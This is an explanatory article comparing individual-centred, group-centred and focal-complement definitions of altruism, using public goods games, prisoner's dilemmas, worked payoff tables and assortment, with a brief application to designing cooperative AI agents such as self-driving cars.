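# Individual-centred and group-centred altruism, and what they imply for designing cooperative AI

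## What are altruism and defection in a group of agents?

In evolutionary biology and game theory, altruism is behaviour that benefits others but leaves the agent that performs it worse off. An agent is anything that acts and fares better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a person or a computer program. In a group, the word "others" is ambiguous. Individual-centred definitions of altruism are based on how a cooperative act affects each of the other members, and group-centred definitions on how it affects the group as a whole. The two definitions differ little when there are only two agents, but in larger groups the same act can be altruistic under one and not the other.

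Biologists have puzzled over altruism since Darwin, because natural selection should remove any behaviour that leaves an organism with fewer offspring. Designers of AI agents face a similar problem. An agent that shares a road or an energy grid with other agents will sometimes be able to help them in ways that leave it worse off, and its designer has to decide whether it should.

A cooperator is an agent that gives up something of its own to help its group. A defector doesn't make this sacrifice but still shares in the benefit. A defector need not have broken a promise or deceived anyone, although the word suggests treachery.

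### Motive and effect

In ordinary speech, people call an act altruistic when the person meant to help, but biologists usually judge it by how it affects the agent and its neighbours. Clavien and Chapuisat, in *Altruism*, call these psychological and reproductive altruism. An act can have the motive without the effect, as when well-meant help never arrives, or the effect without the motive, as when someone gives to charity only to impress colleagues.

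Individual-centred and group-centred altruism are both defined by the effects of behaviour, whatever the intention behind it. Biologists measure these effects in fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that an insect can be an altruist even though it presumably has no conscious thoughts. Sterile worker ants are an extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen to reproduce. Game theorists use the more general word "payoff" for any measure of how well an agent does, such as offspring, money or time saved. Defining altruism by its effects is convenient for software, because we can ask how a program's behaviour affects others without first settling whether it cares about them.

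Effects on fitness may not be enough to identify altruism, although most textbooks suggest they are. In *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, Halperin and Levy point out that a deer that falls into a pit loses fitness while the wolf that eats it gains, yet nobody calls the deer an altruist. They also describe a parasitic hairworm that grows inside a katydid, a kind of cricket. The infected katydid jumps into a pond and drowns, and the worm emerges into the water it needs for breeding. The katydid loses fitness and the worm gains, just as in altruism. Halperin and Levy argue that to tell these cases from real altruism, one must first decide which organism is active, and that counting offspring does not settle this.

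The objection is much weaker in a game, because the rules state which player makes which choice. A different form of it applies to AI agents. When a self-driving car lets another car merge, the software makes the choice but the passenger loses the time. The cost of an AI agent's cooperation usually falls on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, so "a cost to the agent" often means a cost to somebody else.

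### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game in which altruism and self-interest conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, once, whether to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry illustrates it with payoffs in units of fitness:

| First player's choice | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 11 each | First gets 0, second gets 20 |
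| Defects | First gets 20, second gets 0 | 5 each |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 20 by defecting and 11 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first player gets 5 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The second player is in the same position. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 5 each, when they could have had 11 each if both had cooperated.

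A game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs, here 20, 11, 5 and 0, and not their exact size. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, describe the two temptations in this ordering as greed and fear. Greed is the incentive to exploit a partner who cooperates, getting 20 instead of 11. Fear is the incentive to avoid being the only one who cooperates, getting 5 instead of 0.

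### The public goods game

The public goods game carries the same conflict over to larger groups. Each of n players may contribute an amount c to a common pool. An organiser multiplies the pool by a number r and then divides it equally among all n players, including those who contributed nothing. If i players cooperate, the pool holds ci before the multiplication and rci after it, so everyone receives rci/n. Hence:

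- a cooperator's payoff is rci/n − c;
- a defector's payoff is rci/n.

Suppose there are 5 players, the contribution is 1 and the multiplier is 3. Each contribution of 1 then turns into 3, and each player receives 0.6 of it. The possible outcomes are these:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
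| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

This table gives two measures of how much a player loses by cooperating, and they are easy to confuse. The first compares a cooperator with a defector in the same group. In any row where both exist, the cooperator has exactly 1 less, because both receive the same share but only the cooperator contributed. The second compares what a player gets by defecting with what the same player would get by cooperating. A defector in a group with two cooperators gets 1.2. If that player contributes instead, the group has three cooperators and the player gets 0.8. The player loses 0.4 rather than 1, because 0.6 of the player's own contribution comes back.

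*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) illustrates the game with a case where the two measures give different results. The group also has five players, but the multiplier is 5. Three players put in a dollar each, the pool grows to 15 dollars, and everyone receives 3. Each cooperator gains 2 dollars after subtracting the dollar paid in, while each defector gains 3. A defector who switched to cooperating would still gain 3 dollars, because the pool would grow to 20 dollars and the player would receive 4 and pay 1. So an agent can earn less than its neighbours without having given anything up.

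This happens because contributors share in the benefit they produce. The biology paper *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* calls such behaviour a "whole-group" trait, as opposed to an "other-only" trait, whose benefits all go to others. Other-only traits always leave the actor worse off than if it had done nothing, but whole-group traits may not. Whole-group traits have caused much of the confusion over what altruism is.

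### Private, external and social gain

Peña and Nöldeke define three effects of one defector switching to cooperation while everyone else's choices stay fixed. The private gain is the change in the switcher's own payoff. The external gain is the total change in everyone else's payoffs. The social gain is the sum of the two, which is the change in the group's total payoff.

With 5 players and a multiplier of 3, the private gain is −0.4. The other four players gain 0.6 each, so the external gain is 2.4. The social gain is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, which is why the total in the table climbs by 2 from each row to the next. For any public goods game of this form:

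- private gain = rc/n − c;
- external gain = (n − 1)rc/n;
- social gain = (r − 1)c.

None of the three quantities depends on how many others already cooperate, which is a special feature of this game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, by contrast, switching to cooperation against a defector lowers the player's payoff by 5 and raises the partner's by 15, for a social gain of 10. Against a cooperator, it lowers the player's payoff by 9 and raises the partner's by 11, for a social gain of 2.

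To allow for this, Peña and Nöldeke write the gains as functions of k, the number of other players who cooperate. Let P<sub>k</sub> be the payoff of a cooperator with k cooperating co-players, and Q<sub>k</sub> the payoff of a defector with k cooperating co-players. The private gain is then P<sub>k</sub> − Q<sub>k</sub>. The external gain has two parts, because the switch can affect the other cooperators and the remaining defectors differently:

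k(P<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>k−1</sub>) + (n − 1 − k)(Q<sub>k+1</sub> − Q<sub>k</sub>)

The first part covers the k players who were already cooperating, and the second covers the n − 1 − k who still defect. In the five-player game both differences equal 0.6, so every other player gains the same amount. In other games one part can be positive and the other negative. The external gain can then be positive even though some members of the group are worse off, and this is where individual-centred and group-centred definitions start to differ.

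The gains are calculated for a hypothetical switch to cooperation in which nobody else reacts, so they do not predict what happens when other players notice the new cooperator and change their behaviour. Adding up payoffs also only makes sense if they share a unit. Adding offspring to offspring or money to money is fairly easy, but the sum is harder to interpret when one agent saves time for its principal and another saves money.

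### Mixed groups and social dilemmas

A mixed group contains at least one cooperator and at least one defector, as do the groups with one to four cooperators in the table above. The advantage of defectors over cooperators is visible only within these mixed groups. Comparing one group with another shows the opposite pattern, since a player in a group of five cooperators gets 2 and a player in a group of five defectors gets nothing.

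This conflict is usually called a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines it by two properties. Each individual receives a higher payoff for defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Dawes's examples include polluting one's neighbours and using all the energy available. In a public goods game, the first property holds when r is smaller than n, which makes the private gain negative, and the second holds when r is greater than 1. The dilemma therefore exists for every multiplier between 1 and the size of the group, a range that Hintze and Adami also derive and that includes a multiplier of 3 among five players. With two players and a multiplier between 1 and 2, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma.

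Some theorists define social dilemmas more broadly than Dawes, whose first property excludes games in which the better choice depends on what others do. In a snowdrift game, cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate, and in a stag hunt, it is the better choice when enough others do. Peña and Nöldeke count both as social dilemmas because a population can still settle into behaviour that leaves its members worse off than they could be. They also report that researchers have never agreed on exactly what "cooperation" means, and that the disagreement gets worse with more than two players.

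### Why biologists needed a definition

Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator. The call warns the group but also draws attention to the caller. A monkey that kept quiet would hear the others' warnings and run less risk, so over many generations silent monkeys should replace callers. Before biologists could explain why this hasn't happened, they had to define what the caller loses and which monkeys to compare the caller with.

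In *The Causes of Evolution*, Haldane (1932) mathematically modelled traits that are socially valuable but individually disadvantageous. He imagined a tribe in which altruists have fewer children than they otherwise would, but every member has more children in proportion to the number of altruists. This is very nearly a public goods game, with the same threshold. For a dominant gene, Haldane found that a single altruist has a net advantage if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of people in the tribe, just as a contributor to a public goods game profits from its own contribution once r exceeds n.

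Haldane also saw that this was not enough for altruism to last. Even while the altruists' numbers grow, the other members of the tribe benefit without making the sacrifice themselves, so they multiply faster. He doubted that many genes for "absolute altruism" are common in human beings. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, thought Haldane had still been too optimistic about his own model, because altruists whose share of the tribe keeps falling must eventually fall in number too. Hamilton looked instead at who receives the help. Relatives are likely to carry the same gene, so a gene for helping full brothers and sisters can spread if their gain is more than twice the helper's loss. For half-brothers, the gain must be more than four times the loss.

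*A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976) makes the most explicit split between individual and group. Wilson observed that most animals feed, compete and meet predators in small local groups, even if they breed across a much larger population. For example, a caterpillar may be confined to one plant, while the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. For any trait, he compared the change in the actor's own fitness with the change in the fitness of each other member of its local group. Within a single group, the trait becomes more common only if the actor's change is larger than the change for each other member. The group as a whole benefits if the changes for all members, including the actor, add up to more than zero.

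A contribution in the five-player game fails the first test because the contributor's −0.4 is less than the 0.6 that each other player receives, but it passes the second because the group's total is 2. Wilson came to think that biologists had spent too much effort on altruism as such. He thought the fundamental question was whether populations maximise their collective fitness, and considered it secondary whether they did so by selfish or altruistic means. Not everyone would accept that ordering. Kerr, Godfrey-Smith and Feldman (2004) note in *What is altruism?* that interpretations of altruism still differ over who receives the benefit and how to assess the cost.

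### The same choice for designers

Unlike evolved organisms, AI agents have designers. Hintze and Adami stress that people's strategies are complex and hard to predict, whereas a developer can directly program an agent's tendency to cooperate, and a government could regulate it. They imagine a company called Edison that makes self-driving cars. Traffic law does not require its cars to let in a driver who is trying to merge without the right of way, but Edison could program them to do so. This would improve the flow of traffic and slightly delay Edison's own passengers. Edison could also make its cars especially accommodating to other Edison cars, as advertising.

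People disagree about whether Edison ought to build such a car, but a company that decides to build one must still specify what the car should aim for. The car might yield only when this leaves no other driver worse off, or whenever it reduces the total delay on the road. In the five-player game, a designer would not have to choose between these aims, because each contribution raises every other player's payoff as well as the total. On a road, the two aims can conflict. Letting one car in may save its driver a minute but delay each of the three cars behind by ten seconds.

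## How do individual-centred and group-centred definitions of altruism differ?

Suppose letting the other car merge also delays the self-driving car's own passenger by ten seconds. The other four drivers still save thirty seconds between them, and the road as a whole saves twenty. This isn't altruism under an individual-centred definition, because the three drivers behind are worse off, but it can be under a group-centred one, because the total has improved.

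*What is altruism?* compares the individual-centred and group-centred definitions with a third, "focal-complement" definition, which considers what happens when a single agent changes its behaviour. Biologists call the group-centred definition "multilevel". Each definition has a condition for the cost and another for the benefit.

### The three definitions

*Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2002) labels payoffs by the total number of cooperators in a group, which makes it easy to compare the members of a mixed group. In a group of n agents with i cooperators, let α<sub>i</sub> be the payoff of each cooperator and β<sub>i</sub> the payoff of each defector. A cooperator has i − 1 cooperating co-players and a defector has i, so α<sub>i</sub> equals P<sub>i−1</sub> in the earlier notation and β<sub>i</sub> equals Q<sub>i</sub>.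 In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, α<sub>2</sub> is 0.2 and β<sub>2</sub> is 1.2.

The individual-centred definition comes from Uyenoyama and Feldman (1980), in *Theories of kin and group selection*. It has three inequalities:

- α<sub>i</sub> < β<sub>i</sub>, for i from 1 to n − 1: in every mixed group, cooperators earn less than defectors;
- α<sub>i</sub> < α<sub>i+1</sub>, for i from 1 to n − 1: each further cooperator raises the payoff of the existing cooperators;
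- β<sub>i</sub> < β<sub>i+1</sub>, for i from 0 to n − 2: each further cooperator raises the payoff of the remaining defectors.

The group-centred definition goes back to Matessi and Jayakar in 1976, and Sober and Wilson later adopted it in their book *Unto Others*. It keeps the same cost condition but replaces the two benefit conditions with a single one about the group's total:

- α<sub>i</sub> < β<sub>i</sub>, for i from 1 to n − 1: in every mixed group, cooperators earn less than defectors;
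- iα<sub>i</sub> + (n − i)β<sub>i</sub> < (i + 1)α<sub>i+1</sub> + (n − i − 1)β<sub>i+1</sub>, for i from 0 to n − 1: each further cooperator raises the group's total payoff.

The focal-complement definition, from Matessi and Karlin in 1984, changes both conditions. It considers one "focal" agent that switches from defecting to cooperating, and treats the rest of the group as its "complement":

- α<sub>i+1</sub> < β<sub>i</sub>, for i from 0 to n − 1: the switch lowers the focal agent's own payoff;
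- iα<sub>i</sub> + (n − 1 − i)β<sub>i</sub> < iα<sub>i+1</sub> + (n − 1 − i)β<sub>i+1</sub>, for i from 0 to n − 1: the switch raises the summed payoff of everyone else.

Focal-complement altruism requires that switching produce a negative private gain and a positive external gain. The benefit condition of group-centred altruism requires a positive social gain. The individual-centred benefit condition is stricter than a positive external gain, because it requires that none of the others lose.

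All three definitions apply to a game as a whole, since the inequalities have to hold however many others cooperate. This excludes much ordinary cooperation. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, give a stag hunt in which two cooperators get 7 each, a lone cooperator gets 1, and a defector gets 4 whatever its partner does. A player who cooperates alone loses 3 and does its partner no good, so the game meets none of the three definitions, even though both players do best when they both cooperate.

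### Individual and group accounts

It's tempting to assume that a biologist who explains evolution through individuals must use the individual-centred definition, and one who explains it through groups the group-centred one. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show that the choice of explanation and the choice of definition are separate. One can describe a group by the payoffs of its two types, α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub>. Or one can describe it by its total output, π<sub>i</sub>, and the fraction of that output that goes to cooperators, φ<sub>i</sub>. Each description can be calculated from the other:

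- π<sub>i</sub> = iα<sub>i</sub> + (n − i)β<sub>i</sub>;
- φ<sub>i</sub> = iα<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>.

For example, suppose payoffs in the five-player game are counted in offspring, and every player has one offspring plus its payoff. In a group with two cooperators, each cooperator then has 1.2 offspring and each defector has 2.2. Cooperators have 2.4 of the group's 9 offspring, so their share falls from 40% of the parents to about 27% of the offspring. The group still gains from having cooperators, since it would have 11 offspring if three members cooperated instead of two.

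In the group description, the shared cost condition becomes φ<sub>i</sub> < i/n, meaning that cooperators receive less than their proportional share. The group-centred benefit condition becomes π<sub>i+1</sub> > π<sub>i</sub>. The individual-centred conditions keep exactly the same content but are much clumsier in this form. Sober and Wilson held that only the group description gives a real understanding of why altruism evolves, because it follows the causes at work. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith don't try to settle that question. They recommend switching between the descriptions, since each makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see.

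Two biologists can agree on every payoff in a game and still disagree about whether it contains altruism if one uses an individual-centred definition and the other a group-centred one.

### Two meanings of "defection pays"

The claim that defection pays locally can mean that defectors earn more than the cooperators beside them, or α<sub>i</sub> < β<sub>i</sub>. It can also mean that an agent would itself earn more by defecting, or α<sub>i+1</sub> < β<sub>i</sub>. The individual-centred and group-centred definitions use the comparison inside the group, while the focal-complement definition uses the switch. A simple identity connects them for any mixed group:

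α<sub>i+1</sub> − β<sub>i</sub> = (α<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>) + (α<sub>i+1</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>)

The left side is what a defector privately gains by switching to cooperation. On the right, the first bracket is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's before the switch, and the second is how much one more cooperator raises a cooperator's payoff. In the public goods game, the first is −c and the second is rc/n. If contributors got back more than they put in, the private gain would be positive, but the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors would still be −c.

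Kerr and Godfrey-Smith illustrate this with a tandem bicycle race. Two riders share a prize of 20 dollars if they finish in time. Each can spend a dollar on special shoes, and each pair of shoes raises their chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The expected payoffs are:

| First rider's choice | Second rider buys shoes | Second rider wears sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shoes | 9 dollars each | First gets 4, second gets 5 |
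| Wears sneakers | First gets 5, second gets 4 | 0 each |

Buying the shoes gains a rider 4 dollars, whatever the partner does. But if only one rider buys them, that rider ends up a dollar behind the other. The race is a public goods game with two players and a multiplier of 10, because each dollar spent adds 10 dollars to the expected prize.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith suggest that an agent can find out whether cooperation is worthwhile for itself by imagining that it is the last to join a group whose other members have already chosen. It would then compare its payoff from cooperating, α<sub>i+1</sub>, with its payoff from defecting, β<sub>i</sub>, where i is the number of cooperators already in the group. Comparing its payoff with its neighbours' would mislead it, unless its goal is to beat them. A company that saw its cooperative agents earning less than the defectors around them might therefore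 be wrong to conclude that they should defect. It would first have to work out what the same agents would have earned as defectors.

An agent can also lose by an act and still end up with more than its neighbour. Suppose two players have 5 each, and either can give up 1 to destroy 3 of the other's. A player who does this drops to 4 but leaves the other with 2. The act fails the benefit condition of all three definitions of altruism, but it shows that neither measure of cost implies the other.

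The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* describes a choice between defining altruism by an absolute or a relative reduction in fitness. Hamilton (1975) and several later biologists reserved the word "altruism" for absolute losses. Others call these cases "strong altruism" and use "weak altruism" for cases like the shoes, where the helper gains but its neighbours gain more. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that weak altruism doesn't count as altruism in the theory of kin selection, which explains help by the genes that relatives share. The distinction matters because the two kinds spread under different conditions.

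Under the switching measure, the cost of cooperating can depend on what others do. Van Veelen and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which two defectors get 1.5 each and two cooperators get 3 each, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1.5 if the partner defects but by only 1 if the partner cooperates. The game therefore has no single "cost of cooperation", even within a mixed pair, where the cooperator would gain 1.5 by switching and the defector would lose 1.

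Karlin and Matessi's original method had a similar problem. It measured costs and benefits by comparing actual fitness with what it would have been under the other behaviour. Van Veelen and colleagues found that under this method, the cost of cooperating instead of defecting wasn't always the reverse of the cost of defecting instead of cooperating, so both behaviours could come out as favourable, or neither. They propose a version that avoids this inconsistency. The focal-complement definition also avoids it, because it fixes the number of other cooperators before each comparison and requires a loss in every case.

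### Four games compared

In the public goods game, the conditions reduce to limits on the multiplier r. Cooperators always earn c less than the defectors in their group, and each contribution gives every other player rc/n, so the game meets the individual-centred definition for any positive r. It meets the group-centred definition if r is greater than 1, because each contribution then raises the group's total payoff. It meets the focal-complement definition if r is less than n, because the contributor then loses by contributing. The game meets all three definitions when r lies between 1 and n, which is also the range in which it is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense.

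**Five players, multiplier 3.** This multiplier lies inside the range, so the game satisfies all three definitions.

With five players and a multiplier of 6, each contribution of 1 gives every player 1.2, so a player who switches to cooperation gains 0.2. Cooperation is therefore not altruistic under the focal-complement definition, which requires switching to be costly. It still counts as altruism under the other two definitions, because cooperators earn 1 less than defectors in the same group. In a group with two cooperators, the cooperators get 1.4 each and the defectors get 2.4. A defector who cared only about their own payoff would start contributing, because that would raise it to 2.6. With a multiplier of 5, as in Hintze and Adami's example, switching costs nothing, so cooperation also fails the focal-complement definition.

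**Five players, multiplier 0.5.** The pool now shrinks. A contributor loses 0.9 and each of the other four players gains 0.1, so the group as a whole loses 0.5. This is still individual-centred and focal-complement altruism, because the others benefit at the contributor's expense, but it isn't group-centred altruism. If all five contribute, each ends up with −0.5, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. An agent designed to be altruistic in the individual-centred sense could therefore make its group poorer each time it contributes.

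Help that adds nothing to the total also occurs in the hawk-dove game, a textbook game in which two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, doves share it with other doves, and a dove that meets a hawk retreats. In the version that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith use, two hawks get 2 each, two doves get 4 each, and in a mixed pair the hawk gets 5 and the dove 3. If a hawk facing a dove becomes a dove, it gives up 1 and its partner gains 1, so the total stays at 8. The game satisfies the individual-centred definition but neither of the others. It fails the group-centred definition because this switch doesn't raise the total, and the focal-complement definition because a hawk facing another hawk would gain by becoming a dove.

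**Three players, uneven benefits.** To separate group-centred altruism from the other two, we need a game in which cooperation harms someone. Take these payoffs:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 12 |

Suppose three flatmates have a small kitchen to clean, where two people get in each other's way but three can divide up the work. In groups with one or two cooperators, the cooperators earn less than the defectors, and the total payoff rises with each additional cooperator, so the game is group-centred altruism. It isn't individual-centred altruism, because a second cooperator lowers the first one's payoff from 2 to 1.5. Most of the benefit goes to the remaining defector, whose payoff doubles from 3 to 6. It isn't focal-complement altruism either, because the first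 player to cooperate gains, going from 1 to 2.

| Game | Private gain | External gain | Social gain | Individual-centred | Group-centred | Focal-complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players, r = 3 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 players, r = 6 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 players, r = 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 players, first to cooperate | 1 | 4 | 5 | No | Yes | No |
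| 3 players, second to cooperate | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 players, third to cooperate | −2 | 5 | 3 | No | Yes | No |

The verdicts in the last three rows are for the three-player game as a whole.

Focal-complement altruism is not always individual-centred, as a small change to the three-player game shows. If three defectors get 2.5 each instead of 1, the first cooperator loses 0.5 by switching and the other two players gain 0.5 each. Every switch now lowers the agent's own payoff and raises the others' total payoff. But the second cooperator's switch still lowers the first cooperator's payoff, so the game meets the focal-complement and group-centred definitions but not the individual-centred one. Together with the earlier games, this shows that none of the three definitions implies another.

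The definitions differ less when there are only two agents, because "each of the others" and "the others in sum" are then the same agent. Every two-agent game of focal-complement altruism is therefore also individual-centred. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0 satisfies all three definitions, but a prisoner's dilemma can also satisfy these two and fail the group-centred one. If the payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 0, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 3 and gives the partner only 2, so the total falls from 6 to 5. It rises to 8 if the partner then cooperates too.

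### Who is the actor?

The inequalities compare the payoffs of two types of agent, but they don't show which type caused the difference. In the simplest prisoner's dilemma that van Veelen and colleagues discuss, everyone starts with a fitness of 1, and a cooperator gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3. Two cooperators end up with 3 each and two defectors with 1 each. In a mixed pair, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 4. In a second, hypothetical population, everyone starts with 3 and nobody gives anything away, but some individuals are thieves, who gain 1 by robbing a partner of 3. Two honest individuals keep 3 each, and two thieves rob each other and end up with 1 each. In a mixed pair, the honest individual gets 0 and the thief 4. The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, so all three definitions class the honest individuals as altruists, although they only refrain from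 stealing.

Halperin and Levy argue that biologists' definitions since Hamilton have all relied on a prior distinction between an actor and a recipient. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013), for example, starts from a "focal actor" that carries the relevant gene, then traces the effects of its action through the population. Relying on this distinction would be harmless if biologists could identify the actor independently, but Halperin and Levy find problems with each way of doing so.

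One proposal is that an altruist must have the goal of benefiting another organism, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to achieve that benefit. This excludes the deer that falls into a pit, but it includes a warbler that raises a cuckoo chick. Jonathan Birch proposed instead that natural selection must recently have maintained the behaviour because it helped others and despite its cost to the actor. Halperin and Levy reply that selection also keeps many hosts vulnerable to their parasites, because defences would cost the hosts more than they saved. *Kin Selection* raises a different objection, to including selection history in the definition of the related concept of cooperation. Such a definition would rightly exclude an elephant whose dung happens to feed beetles, but biologists could no longer classify a behaviour before knowing how it evolved. The definition would also make it true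 by definition that selection explains cooperation, which ought to be a discovery.

Another proposal defines the actor as whichever organism controls the behaviour. Halperin and Levy test this on sterile worker ants, the standard example of altruism in biology. In some species, chemical signals from the queen or other workers keep a worker sterile. In others, temperature or food during early development prevents functional ovaries from forming. Some workers do lay eggs, but their nest-mates eat the eggs. It's hard to find a sacrifice that the worker controls in these cases, and one could equally describe the queen as exploiting her workers. Because the queen and workers evolved together, Halperin and Levy expect both to have a fine-grained influence on the outcome.

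Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of an organism's success, does not settle the matter either. It adds an organism's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, to its own reproduction, so calculating it requires already knowing which effects to credit to which organism. If a well-fed vampire bat gives blood to a hungry one, the benefit must be credited to either the giver or the receiver, because crediting both would count it twice. Some biologists hope to avoid this choice by using regression, a statistical method that estimates how well an individual's genes predict its own fitness and its partner's. Halperin and Levy adapt an example from Allen, Nowak and E. O. Wilson to show that this fails. The regression gives identical results for an imagined population in which carriers of a gene share their food and another in which the carriers are skilled thieves who are bad at guarding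 what they have.

Halperin and Levy see three ways forward. Biologists might still find a criterion for actors, though Halperin and Levy doubt it. They might drop the category of altruism, though this would do some harm to a large body of research. Or they might treat altruism as a useful way of looking at an interaction, and accept that viewing the same interaction as exploitation may be just as useful.

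The best reply starts from the focal-complement definition, because a change in behaviour is always a change in some particular individual's behaviour. We can test whether the worker's compliance is altruistic by varying her behaviour while holding the queen's fixed, and whether the queen's manipulation is selfish by doing the reverse. Both can be true at once. Halperin and Levy object that hosts would then count as altruists towards their parasites, since they too could be said to comply. But that doesn't follow if the host really would do worse by resisting than by giving in, because giving in then fails the cost condition. The host is worse off only compared with having no parasite at all, which was never one of its options. The reply doesn't cover a host that would gain by resisting but has never evolved the means. In that case we have to decide whether resistance was an available behaviour,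 and we can't do that from the payoffs alone.

Another option is to accept some of the odd results. *Kin Selection* concludes that any technical definition of cooperation sharpens a vague everyday idea and will sometimes conflict with intuition. A few strange cases are then tolerable, as long as the definition still picks out roughly the right phenomena. Woodford (2019), in *The many meanings of "cost" and "benefit"*, goes further, arguing that an organism's behaviour may have several equally valid descriptions, each with its own currency of cost and benefit.

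In the games of giving and stealing, the three definitions still correctly describe who gains and who loses when an agent changes its behaviour. They don't cover whether the cooperator is generous or the defector is a thief, because that depends on what each was entitled to at the start, which isn't in the payoff table.

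## When does altruistic behaviour spread, and when does it die out?

A payoff table also doesn't show who meets whom. A cooperator does well among other cooperators and badly among defectors, even when the game is the same. Whether cooperation spreads therefore depends on how groups form as well as on the payoffs. In biology, a behaviour spreads when the organisms that carry it leave more offspring on average than those that don't. Much the same arithmetic applies when players, human or artificial, copy whoever earns more.

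### Strong and weak altruism in random groups

In the standard model, a large population splits at random into groups of n. The members of each group play the game once and reproduce according to their payoffs. The groups then dissolve, and the offspring form new ones.

In Wilson's terms, cooperation in the five-player game is strong altruism when the multiplier is 3, because switching to it leaves the contributor worse off. It is weak altruism when the multiplier is 6, because the contributor gains but the others gain more. Defectors earn more than the cooperators in their own group in both games. Yet when groups are random, cooperators die out at a multiplier of 3 and take over at a multiplier of 6.

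This follows from what Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call the Matessi-Jayakar proposition. If α<sub>i+1</sub> < β<sub>i</sub> for every i from 0 to n − 1, switching to cooperation always lowers the switcher's fitness, so defectors take over and rare cooperators can't return. If α<sub>i+1</sub> > β<sub>i</sub> for every i, cooperators take over and rare defectors can't return.

The proof relies on the fact that in random groups, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of co-players. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, the average cooperator's payoff exceeds the average defector's by

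Σ (n−1 choose i) p<sup>i</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−1−i</sup> (α<sub>i+1</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

The last bracket is the private gain from cooperating when i others cooperate, and the terms before it give the probability of meeting exactly i cooperators, so the sum is an average of private gains. If every private gain is negative, the average is negative for any value of p, and the cooperators' share falls in every generation. The size of the external gain does not affect this, because cooperators and defectors receive equal amounts of help from others.

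The proposition doesn't cover games in which the private gain changes sign. Among the three flatmates with the small kitchen, the first to cooperate gains 1, the second loses 1.5 and the third loses 2. If such groups form at random, cooperators increase while they are rare and decrease once they are common, so the population settles at about 22% cooperators. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith describe the opposite pattern for tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. A few tit-for-tat players among constant defectors die out, but they take over if there are enough of them at the start.

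### Losing in every group and winning on average

Cooperators can survive strong altruism if groups don't form at random. Suppose the multiplier is 3 again, and ten players form two groups of five:

| Group | Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Defectors | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Second | 1 | −0.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Average over both | | 1.04 | | 0.96 |

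The cooperators earn 1 less than the defectors within each group, but 0.08 more when averaged across the groups. This happens because four of the five cooperators are in the group where everyone does well, and four of the five defectors are in the group where everyone does badly. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If each player has one offspring plus its payoff, cooperators grow from 50% of the population to 51%. But if the next generation formed its groups at random, the cooperators' share would drop to about 46%. If the two groups never mixed, the share would keep falling within each group until defectors had taken over both, which was Hamilton's objection to Haldane's tribe. For cooperation to keep spreading, something has to bring cooperators together again in every generation.

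### How much assortment is enough?

Assortment is the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors meet cooperators. Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, measures it as the probability that a random groupmate of a random cooperator cooperates, minus the probability that a random groupmate of a random defector cooperates.

In the two groups above, four cooperators each have three cooperators among their four co-players, and the fifth has none, so the probability that a cooperator's co-player cooperates is 0.6. One defector has only cooperators as co-players, and the other four each have one cooperator among their four, so the probability for defectors is 0.4. Assortment is the difference, 0.2. It would be 0 in random groups and 1 if cooperators met only cooperators and defectors met only defectors.

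In a public goods game, each cooperating co-player adds the same amount, rc/n, to a player's payoff. The average cooperator therefore differs from the average defector in only two ways. It bears the private gain or loss from its own contribution, and it has more cooperating co-players, by (n − 1) times the assortment. Since (n − 1)rc/n is the external gain, cooperators do better than defectors when

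private gain + assortment × external gain > 0.

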